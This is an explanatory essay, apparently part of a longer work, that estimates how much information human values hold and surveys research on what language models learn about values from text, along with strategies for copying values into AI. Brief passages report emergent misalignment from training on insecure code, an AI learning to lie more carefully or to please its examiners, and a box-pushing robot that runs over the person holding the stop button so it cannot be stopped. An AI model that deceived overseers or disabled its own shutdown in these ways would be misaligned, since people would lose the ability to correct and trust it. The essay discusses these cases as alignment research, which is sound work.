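Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and the instructions for growing them are in the genome. The number of legs a person has is hardly heritable, because the genome specifies legs so reliably that few of the differences between people are genetic. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people are missing a leg, 990 because of accidents or disease and ten because of a genetic condition. Genes then account for only about one percent of the differences.

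A trait can also be highly heritable when no gene contains any information about it. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings in America, wearing them was highly heritable, because nearly all the variation in who wore them went along with a difference in chromosomes.

The same applies to the number of bits in a person's values. In a hypothetical village, everyone has learned the same 5,000 norms, which take 250,000 bits to describe. The villagers differ only in how strictly they keep the norms, and their genes alone determine which of four levels of strictness they have. The heritability of norm-keeping is 100 percent, but the genetic differences supply just two bits about each villager. The 250,000 bits came from other people, and they don't add to the variation because every villager has learned them.

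Heritable differences can contribute only a limited amount of information. Listing the places where one copy of the genome differs from another takes about 5 megabytes, and each person has two copies. Describing a particular person's genome therefore takes at most about 10 megabytes beyond a standard human genome. The heritability of a value doesn't indicate how much of those 10 megabytes is related to that value.

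### What a shared value can come from

Dividing values by who holds them shows how many times each part has to be described. Anything that everyone shares needs to be described only once. Using the earlier rough figures, one society's norms take about 31 kilobytes, so the norms of 5,000 societies would take about 160 megabytes. One person's relationships and tastes take about 12 kilobytes, so those of eight billion people would take more than 90 terabytes.

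The division doesn't show where any of the parts came from. Every known society cooks food, but children learn to cook from other people. A universal value could be an innate drive, or the result of canalization, in which development reaches the same outcome by different routes. People everywhere could also learn it from similar experiences, which may be how they come to fear death. Societies could also have invented similar rules separately, because all of them had to stop people fighting over food. Curry and colleagues allow for both instincts and inventions, and the psychologist Paul Bloom noted in a published comment that they make no specific claims about which parts of morality are innate.

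The causes of differences are just as ambiguous. Two societies may differ because of transmitted culture, evoked culture or both, and two sisters because of their genes, their friends or chance events before birth.

To separate these causes, researchers have to change the genome or the surroundings and see whether the value remains. Harlow tested whether infant monkeys valued soft contact apart from food by giving them a cloth mother that never fed them. But nobody could ethically raise a group of children with no concept of property to see whether they would invent it.

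## Which parts of human values language models learn from text

Apes raised in human homes had much of a human upbringing without a human genome. A language model has neither, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

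In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then usually turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example answers and on ratings of its responses. Whatever a text-only model gets right about human values after pretraining alone must come from the text. What a chatbot gets right may also come from the people who wrote the examples and gave the ratings, and many tests use only chatbots.

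### Bodily and emotional drives

Hunger, pain and loneliness appear in text mainly through their effects. People write about meals, complain of backache and tell friends they miss them, but they seldom explain what hunger feels like, because readers already know. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model often doesn't need a body because people with bodies wrote its training text, which already contains the products of their physical and social experience.

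Xu and colleagues asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting a word is or how much one experiences the thing by smell. They then checked whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings agreed with one another. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that don't ask about a particular sense or movement, 4 of 24 on scales about the senses and 2 of 20 on scales about movements. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales.

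In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), both GPT models' ratings of how good or bad a word's meaning is correlated above 0.90 with people's average ratings. For how much a word involves the feet and legs, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. Images may therefore supply something that text lacks, although the two models probably differ in other ways too.

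Text seems to preserve what people consider good or bad very well, but a rating scale specifies which feature the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", without a rating scale and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. Compared with people, the models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37, while the patterns of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When the same models rated words on 14 named scales, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89.

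The models had therefore learned much more about emotion than they produced unprompted. But even a perfect score would leave out the part of a drive that makes people act, because ratings of a word like "thirst" record only how people judge the word.

### Stated norms and judgments about cases

Norms appear most directly in text, because people write them down in laws, scriptures and advice columns. Judgments about particular cases appear in novels, court reports and online arguments. People tend to mention a norm when somebody breaks it, even if it is usually too obvious to state.

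*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) compared pretrained models with their chatbot versions on 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When asked directly, the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters did only slightly better than guessing, and the one with 70 billion answered about 75 percent correctly. The Llama chatbots did about eight percentage points better than the pretrained models, which might suggest that later training teaches the norms.

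The researchers then tested the pretrained models with a program that used no human verdicts. It searched for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions. The labels it found were at least 81 percent accurate for all four models, better than the chatbots' answers. Pretraining had evidently taught the models to tell acceptable behavior from unacceptable, even though they didn't show this when asked directly.

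The method worked less well for comparisons of degree. With the smaller Llama, accuracy on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant rose only from 52 to 60 percent, while accuracy on everyday wrongs rose from 65 to 86 percent. Some of the longer cases about everyday wrongs came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault, so the pretraining data may have included both the cases and the verdicts.

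Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of seven pretrained models and their further-trained versions. They used a theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these concerns, they averaged a model's activity on scenarios about it and subtracted the average on other scenarios. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the activity shifts when the concern comes up.

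In all seven pretrained models, each direction helped identify Reddit posts that people had labelled with the matching concern, though some of these effects were weak. Later training strengthened the signal for care in one Llama model and weakened all five signals in one Qwen model. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 tests, so the directions affect what the models output.

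Later training can also erode values that a model picked up from text. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a small Llama model on text that encouraged compassion, then trained it further on either general helpfulness or coding. The coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version on English questions about the treatment of animals.

Language models and people can agree on a moral decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested decisions about whether to report a crime, varying its severity and how close the people involved were. The models' decisions closely matched people's, but there was uneven agreement between models and people about which moral concerns were at stake.

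### Cultural variants

A language model can learn a society's norms only if someone writes about them. For example, BaYaka children carry plates of food between households, and this is on record only because researchers saw it.

In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that language models' answers on psychological measures were unusual by world standards, and closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 newer models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and found a similar pattern. They used ten survey questions, on topics such as religion, abortion and trust, to place the models on a map that arranges countries by their values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the half of the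 map associated with tolerance and self-expression.

A model's exact position on the map means much less. Nguyen and Ahmad found that in 49 of 117 cases, a model's answers varied more with rewording and random sampling than the models differed from one another. Changing the tone of the instructions could move a model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Tests of chatbots can't rule out later training as a cause of the Western tilt, which earlier researchers attributed to the training text.

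These are a model's answers when nobody specifies a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent chatbots how people in 40 countries would answer, and compared the results with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind. When asked about earlier years, they showed only part of the actual change, added change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. The lag may exist because text about a country accumulates over decades, so older descriptions outnumber recent ones.

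Models also understate how much people in the same country differ. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that simulated answers clustered much more tightly than real ones. This is a serious omission because most variation in survey values is between people in the same country. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgments changed with the language of the question, but the changes only occasionally matched native speakers' values.

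### Individual taste

Most people write little about their tastes, and many write almost nothing. A few publish diaries or hundreds of restaurant reviews.

Even if everyone did, a model couldn't store it all. By the earlier rough estimate, describing the relationships and tastes of eight billion people would take more than 90 terabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, less than one six-hundredth of that. Pretraining can teach a model which tastes usually go together, but the model has to learn a particular person's tastes from that person or from records about them.

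Some systems therefore ask people to describe their preferences, then use a language model to turn the descriptions into numbers that a program can act on. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether such numbers could all come from one stable set of preferences measured in dollars, and found them inconsistent. An error in the numbers could come from the person's description or from the model's reading of it.

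A record of someone's choices may be more reliable. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts a new person's next choice from that person's earlier choices in the experiment.

### The relative strength of motives

People often write that they value both honesty and kindness, but they seldom write how much of one they would give up for the other. Their choices reveal more about this. Centaur, a Llama model with extra training on people's choices, shows how much such data adds to text. For people outside that training data, it gave the option they chose a typical probability of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for the same Llama model without the extra training and 57 percent for specialised psychological models.

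Text alone therefore did nearly as well as theories psychologists had built for particular experiments. Training on the records of choices then improved predictions by about 0.2 bits per choice. Centaur also predicted people better than the original model in experiments unlike those it had trained on, including a test of logical reasoning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that interpreting such results requires a careful look at the training data. Many of the experiments also involve small rewards in simple games, which may reveal little about how people weigh a career against a family.

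Language models reproduce some of the ways circumstances change people's priorities. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest, although similar changes affect people substantially.

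Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the relative strength of models' own stated preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

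where Φ converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the value a model placed on saving *N* lives, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal values. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favoring either country if asked directly. The researchers suspect that models' preferences become more alike with scale because the models train on overlapping text. But they didn't compare the exchange rates with those of the people who wrote that text, so the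 study doesn't show that the model absorbed its rates from them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test of coherence. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

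| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every version, but the largest model wasn't the most coherent. The two studies conflict less than they seem, because one small dip is enough to fail the strict test. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of getting each of the six steps right, it would pass only about 74 percent of comparisons. Models can therefore have a fairly stable overall ranking and still be unreliable about fine differences.

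Language models' priorities also depend on how researchers measure them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

### The dispute over few dimensions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Related work found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control this change. The change can extend from bad code to false medical advice and praise for Hitler.

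Some people infer that values occupy few dimensions. They argue that if one direction governs such different kinds of wrongdoing, the model must represent much of morality along it. Training a model to be good in several respects might then make it better in other respects in the same way.

The reply, like the earlier one about elephants, is that a direction only points to a concept. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up a model's activity at some point and *v* is the direction for goodness, the model's score for what it is reading is

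*s* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ.

*v* consists of 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8 kilobytes. But computing *h* from a sentence about a stolen wallet requires billions of weights, and *v* has no meaning without them.

A defender of the low-dimensional view accepted that the content is in the weights, and proposed a looser upper limit of 8 gigabytes for a decent approximation of goodness. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up that much space at one byte per parameter, including everything else it has learned. The defender also expected fewer than ten directions to explain most of the variation in how people judge actions. Yu and colleagues set out to find five directions, so their results don't settle how many there are.

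Emergent misalignment can occur even if values are complex. The instruction "Do the opposite of what a decent person would do" can be short because it relies on the reader already understanding decency. A few thousand examples of bad code could work similarly, by selecting a kind of character the model had learned from text. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that models connect different kinds of wrongdoing than that wrongdoing is simple to describe.

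### Representing values and being moved by them

A pretrained model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter, so it must represent motives that it doesn't consistently act on. Chatbots behave more consistently, but they can state a preference without being motivated by it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the difference with seven chatbots. They first confirmed that each chatbot's choices between outcomes formed a coherent ranking. Then they asked each one to translate text and to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Like the piñata game in Bucharest, this tests whether performance improves when more is at stake. Other models judged pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

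| Comparison | How often the first won | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The chatbots could do better work when told to, but the chance of an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to its quality. They did worse when success would fund something harmful, so a task's purpose can affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, which suggests that this reaction comes from later training.

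Other evidence suggests that models' preferences sometimes affect their behavior. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the recipient of a donation affected how long models persisted at the task that earned it. Persistence may be easier to shift than the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

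### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that models' grasp of human values should make people more optimistic about alignment. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long stressed that human value is complex, which makes it hard to specify what an AI should aim for.

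Barnett thinks that GPT-4 came close to providing a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is, with judgment approaching an average person's. He thinks MIRI had treated this as a major unsolved problem, though he doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand values. An AI that merely understands values might lie or stay silent about them, whereas engineers could in principle connect such a function to a system that pursues whatever scores highly. Barnett leaves open whether an AI would care about the function's answers.

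MIRI's defenders reply that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out what people value, and worried instead about how to make it act on that knowledge. One reader nevertheless agreed that opinion had shifted. This reader recalled that in 2007 people thought even approximate human values could not be extracted safely, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill everyone first.

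The tests support Barnett on ordinary cases, since even pretrained models contain enough information to sort everyday behavior much as people do. They support him less on degrees and trade-offs, where models' answers are inconsistent. A system choosing among outcomes would depend on judgments about those degrees and trade-offs.

Another reader objected that the function has to be more accurate the harder a system searches for high scores. Suppose it overrates one plan in a thousand. Someone who asks about ten ordinary plans will probably never notice. A system that searches a million plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand overrated ones, and its final choice could easily be one of them.

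## What each way of counting implies for copying values into AI

A language model that judged every case well would be only one way to get human values into an AI. Engineers could also copy the brain's innate rewards, simulate human development, or try to steer an AI's values as they form. Each strategy copies something different, so a figure that matters for one may not matter for another.

| Strategy | What engineers would have to copy | Approximate size |
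|---|---|---|
| Copy the rewards | The innate drives behind human social behavior | 40 kilobytes to 12 megabytes |
| Copy the product | Patterns in what people write and choose | An unknown part of a model of about 140 gigabytes |
| Rerun development | A genome, an egg and a set of surroundings | 780 megabytes for the genome, unknown for the rest |
| Guide value formation | Rewards and experiences that suit the AI | Unknown |

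The first size covers the earlier guesses about reward code, from the shortest program to the longest stretch of DNA.

### Copy the rewards

Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, through planning and trial and error. He calls it brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). Its programmers would have to write a reward function, which he considers the most important choice they would make. The human reward function leads at least some people to be kind and follow norms, so it could be a good starting point. Marblestone agrees in Asterisk, but adds that if language models can reach general intelligence without this kind of architecture, Byrnes's theory of the brain won't be much use for AI safety.

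Short reward code can still be very hard to get right. *We need a field of reward function design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the signs, a change that takes one bit to describe, would make the same program extremely good at losing. Other mistakes are harder to notice. A penalty for lying can only apply to lies that somebody catches, so an AI may learn to lie more carefully.

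In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes would copy only some human drives into AI. He would leave out spite and the urge to pick fights, and keep a reward for other people's happiness and a reward for their approval. The happiness reward is dangerous on its own, since an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes the approval reward would produce something like pride in being honest and respecting what people want.

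The two rewards would need the right balance. Byrnes reasons that a strong enough reward for happiness would override everything else, and a weak enough one would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the AI without taking over. He grants that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't identify the right setting. Specifying one of 1,000 settings takes only ten bits, but finding the right one by trial and error could be disastrous with a powerful AI.

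A human reward function also relies on a human body. Byrnes thinks the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings partly through its own, and an AI might have no hunger or fear to start from. Engineers could instead show the AI many videos, then find and label its concepts of human emotions. But nobody has a complete account of human emotions to guide the labelling. The AI may not need a whole working body, though. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet.

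Upbringing matters too, but it can't replace the drives. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward* calls it a mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough. The apes raised in human homes kept many chimpanzee motives, which supports this. The right drives may also not be enough without a suitable childhood. Byrnes points out that human drives have only ever operated in a human body and culture, and at human speed.

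He also worries that an AI with the wrong innate detectors for people might care as little about them as people do about bacteria, or might spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks an AI could also follow social norms while gradually changing them until they allowed what it had wanted all along.

Human decency may also depend on people having similar amounts of power. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught. An AI far more intelligent than people might be certain that nobody would catch it. He thinks pride in one's honesty can survive such an imbalance of power, but not automatically.

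His favorite plan is to build an AI that enjoys working out what is true and tells people even when they don't want to hear it. The AI would study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less. In Liron Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), he said he had no viable plan. When Shapira asked him again in 2026 for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, he said 90 percent if he had to pick a number.

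Byrnes's main reason for hope is that humans exist. If he is right that the brain learns through rewards and planning, humans show that a system that learns this way needn't be ruthless. This is good evidence that a suitable reward function can exist in a human brain, but not that researchers will find one for a machine in time.

### Copy the product

Genes, upbringing and culture all shape what people write, and language models learn from that writing. Engineers don't have to separate these influences or know how the brain produces values. Once a model has learned what people mean by honesty, engineers can ask for it with a short instruction.

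In the 2026 interview, Byrnes gives a reason to expect models trained this way to be fairly nice. A pretrained model outputs what it predicts a person would write next, rather than choosing words for their results. An AI that chooses by results may harm someone if that works better. Shapira describes a simple demonstration where a robot must push boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. A search for the highest score finds a route that runs the person over first, because then nobody can stop the robot.

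Most chatbots also get some training on results, such as whether they solved a math problem. Byrnes thinks this added little compared with pretraining, at least as of early 2026. He cites a paper that compared models before and after such training. When the trained model found the right answer on its first try, the original could usually find it within 1,000 tries. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. He estimates that pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands of bits, because a model with random weights would almost never produce the answer. He acknowledges he doesn't know what methods the AI companies use internally.

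A few bits can still change behavior a lot. One reader of *We need a field of reward function design* suggests that pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, and that later training selects among them. If so, later training could produce most of the model's alignment while adding very little information. A mistake in it could also do great harm, as swapping the signs of the rewards does in AlphaZero.

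Byrnes expects imitation to stop working when an AI moves into subjects that nobody has written about. If the AI keeps changing its own weights there, it needs a test for which changes to keep, and he thinks the only workable one is whether a change gets results. The more the AI learned this way, the less would remain of the kindness it had picked up from people. He also doubts that language models can learn in such an open-ended way, but his argument about values doesn't depend on that. The argument requires only that nobody finds a way to select for kindness as well as results.

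Text can also leave out what people don't express. Tests suggest that language models are reliable on common norms but less so on fine trade-offs. Records of people's choices can fill some of these gaps, but they don't cover choices that nobody has faced or recorded.

### Rerun development

The genome bound applies most literally to the strategy of simulating human development, in which engineers would load a human genome and an egg into a computer, simulate growth and childhood, and then study the adults. Dearnaley puts the starting data at roughly 10 gigabytes.

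The computation would be far larger than the data. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and detailed molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one adult-sized body for 18 years would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ updates to individual atoms. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates per second would need about 10²⁶ years. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by approximating, as AI systems already do when they predict how proteins fold. But even if the simulation ran 10²⁰ times faster, simulating one person would take about a million years, and learning about norms would require simulating whole societies.

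Accurate simulations of people might be able to suffer, a possibility Dearnaley sets aside for the sake of argument. Researchers can't ethically deprive real children of care to see what happens to their values, and the same objection could apply to simulated children. Less accurate simulations might avoid this problem, but they might also leave out whatever makes people care about things.

Another option is whole brain emulation, which means scanning an adult brain and running a copy of it. This skips development but requires a much longer description. By the earlier figures, listing one brain's connections and their strengths would take about 500 terabytes. Byrnes would like researchers to develop brain scanning before anyone builds brain-like AGI, but he warns that it would be hard to get an emulation running without changing the person's character. An emulated person might also behave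 differently after gaining enormous power over everyone else.

### Guide value formation

Pope expects that people will be able to shape an AI's values indirectly, much as he and Turner think the genome shapes human values. Engineers would choose rewards and experiences that made good values likely to form, even if those rewards and experiences were quite unlike the ones that work on children.

On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope compares two ways to reproduce a painting. Copying only its appearance misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, while repeating the process that made it reproduces those features at least partly, even if the copier never thought of them. This is a good reason to copy a process when nobody can list everything that matters about the result, and it supports copying the brain's rewards or simulating development. But repeating the process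 still requires knowing which parts of it to keep, and people know much less about how values form than about how to paint.

The amount of information needed to copy values into an AI depends on what the AI already has. Suppose engineers plan 10,000 training episodes and choose each from a library of a million situations. If the AI already has the library, they need to supply only the list of choices, which would take about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The library itself might fill many gigabytes.

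It is also unclear how the genome's indirect methods work. One reader who discussed this with Pope gave two possible explanations of imprinting in chicks. A crude detector might help the brain label the concept of "mother" so that later decisions could refer to it, or the detector might only trigger rewards, and the chick might form the concept because it helps the chick get them. The reader suspected that both happen. If rewards are enough, engineers could concentrate on choosing them well, but if labels matter, the AI would also need something like the learned predictors that Byrnes describes.

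A learner could draw the wrong lesson even from a well-chosen set of experiences. A chick that imprints on a red box has learned as its genes allow. Similarly, an AI might behave well in every training episode because it has learned to please its examiners.

### How much an AI would have to know

Dearnaley estimates how much an AI would have to know about people before they could reasonably trust it, which none of these sizes measures. The estimate is based on how much people read to learn how to care for animals and children. The AI would only need to know enough to avoid disaster while it learned the rest, and its final understanding of human values could be far larger.

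| What the estimate is based on | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one species in a zoo | Ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine | 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte |
| Raising a child | Ten times as much as a handful of good parenting books | 100 megabytes |
| Looking after people in general | 100 long books on each of 100 subjects | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte |

This gives the range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. The zoo estimate sets a low standard, because some species hardly breed in captivity. Dearnaley replies that that level of treatment would still be much better than extinction if the AI wanted to improve. Unlike zoo animals, people could also tell it what was wrong.

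The parenting estimate starts from the observation that about 10 megabytes of good advice can make a noticeable difference. The total is ten times that, but the factor of ten is a guess. Dearnaley thinks parents learn more of what they need to know than they get from instinct, because people with bad parents often become bad parents themselves. But children both inherit their parents' genes and learn from their parents, so this pattern can't show which matters more.

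The top of the range depends on what counts as already available. Dearnaley assumes the AI can use a language model and the Internet, which would already contain much of what is in those 10,000 books, so a reading list might be enough. Identifying one book out of 100 million takes 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 takes about 34 kilobytes, which is about three million times smaller than 100 gigabytes. Dearnaley suggests using such a bibliography but doesn't lower the estimate to reflect it.

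Dearnaley also argues that small errors needn't be fatal. An AI that had 99.9 percent of 100 megabytes right would still have 100,000 bytes wrong, but in most fields a few essentials matter much more than the details, and evolved systems tend to have feedback that limits the damage from a single fault. Some errors still matter a great deal. Someone who has memorised 99.99 percent of a medical textbook but thinks strychnine cures colds would be a terrible doctor.

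To test the idea, Dearnaley imagines that people discover the books and Internet of an extinct alien species and try to raise a new generation of its children. Dearnaley puts the chance that they would accidentally poison the first group of children below 10 percent. Dearnaley thinks the people would probably soon do better than abusive alien parents, because they could consult the aliens' parenting forums and listen to the children's complaints.

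The people in this story want the children to thrive, as zookeepers and most parents do. This is the weakest point in the estimate, because Dearnaley assumes an AI that is cautious and already trying to learn what people value. The 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes therefore cover what the AI would need to know about those values, but not whatever would make it care about them.

### Whether a narrow channel makes values learnable

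Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from the small size of the genome. They argue that evolution therefore had to control behavior through a few simple signals, and that a machine could work out these signals by watching people. On this view, human inconsistency is a good sign, because one would expect it if the brain compressed complicated goals into a few numbers and lost some detail.

The calculation behind this argument uses Abbeel and Ng's formula. Suppose a person's goals are a weighted sum of *k* features, such as comfort and safety. To imitate the person well, a machine needs no more than about

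*m* = 2*k* ln(2*k*/*δ*) / [*ε*(1 − *γ*)]²

demonstrations. Here *ε* is how far the machine may fall short of the person's performance, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure, and *γ* is how much the person values a reward one step later compared with one now. With *ε* at 0.1, *δ* at 0.05 and *γ* at 0.99, the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten.

Those totals depend as much on the person's patience as on the number of features. If *γ* is 0.9 instead of 0.99, the total for 1,000 features falls a hundredfold to 210 million. The totals are also sufficient numbers, so smaller ones might be enough.

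More seriously, the formula assumes the machine can already recognise the features. It counts the demonstrations needed to learn how much weight a person gives to comfort or fairness, but not what it takes to recognise a fair outcome. One dimension can stand for something that takes a very long description, as the direction for "elephant" does.

Having only a few kinds of reward also doesn't limit how much people can learn from experience. A child whose brain has only ten kinds of reward can still learn thousands of norms. One critic of the argument adds that any good learning algorithm favors simple solutions, so values could be fairly simple even without a genetic bottleneck.

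The argument makes a testable prediction. If people's values have about ten dimensions, a program's ability to predict someone's choices should improve quickly and then level off after about 150 comparisons. But that result might only show that ten dimensions explain people's answers to the questions on the test. The result also wouldn't apply to AI systems. A defender of the argument concedes that an AI without such a bottleneck might have values that are harder for people to work out than human values.

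### If the genome's share is small, or large

If innate drives take up about 100 kilobytes and nearly everything else in human values comes from experience, researchers might be able to write out the drives in full. But an AI with those drives could still acquire very different values depending on the society it learned from, so its makers would have to decide what it should experience and whose norms it should learn. Human text would be especially useful, because it contains much of what isn't in the genome.

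Reverse-engineering human social drives could be worthwhile even if they make up only a small share of the information in human values. A few kilobytes could determine whether an AI enjoyed people's company or ignored them, and an AI might not learn to enjoy their company from text alone.

Now suppose the drives take up 10 megabytes, with many detailed rules about when to feel sympathy, jealousy or shame. Copying them by hand would be much harder, and a simplified version might leave out something essential. Text might also be a poorer guide, because people can't describe rules they aren't aware of. But development would probably produce more similar values in different surroundings, so an accurate copy of the drives would more reliably produce human-like values.

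Dearnaley's range would hardly change in either case, because it is based on books rather than DNA. The computation needed to simulate a human body wouldn't change either. A language model that has learned a norm from text has learned it whether the norm began as an instinct or a custom.
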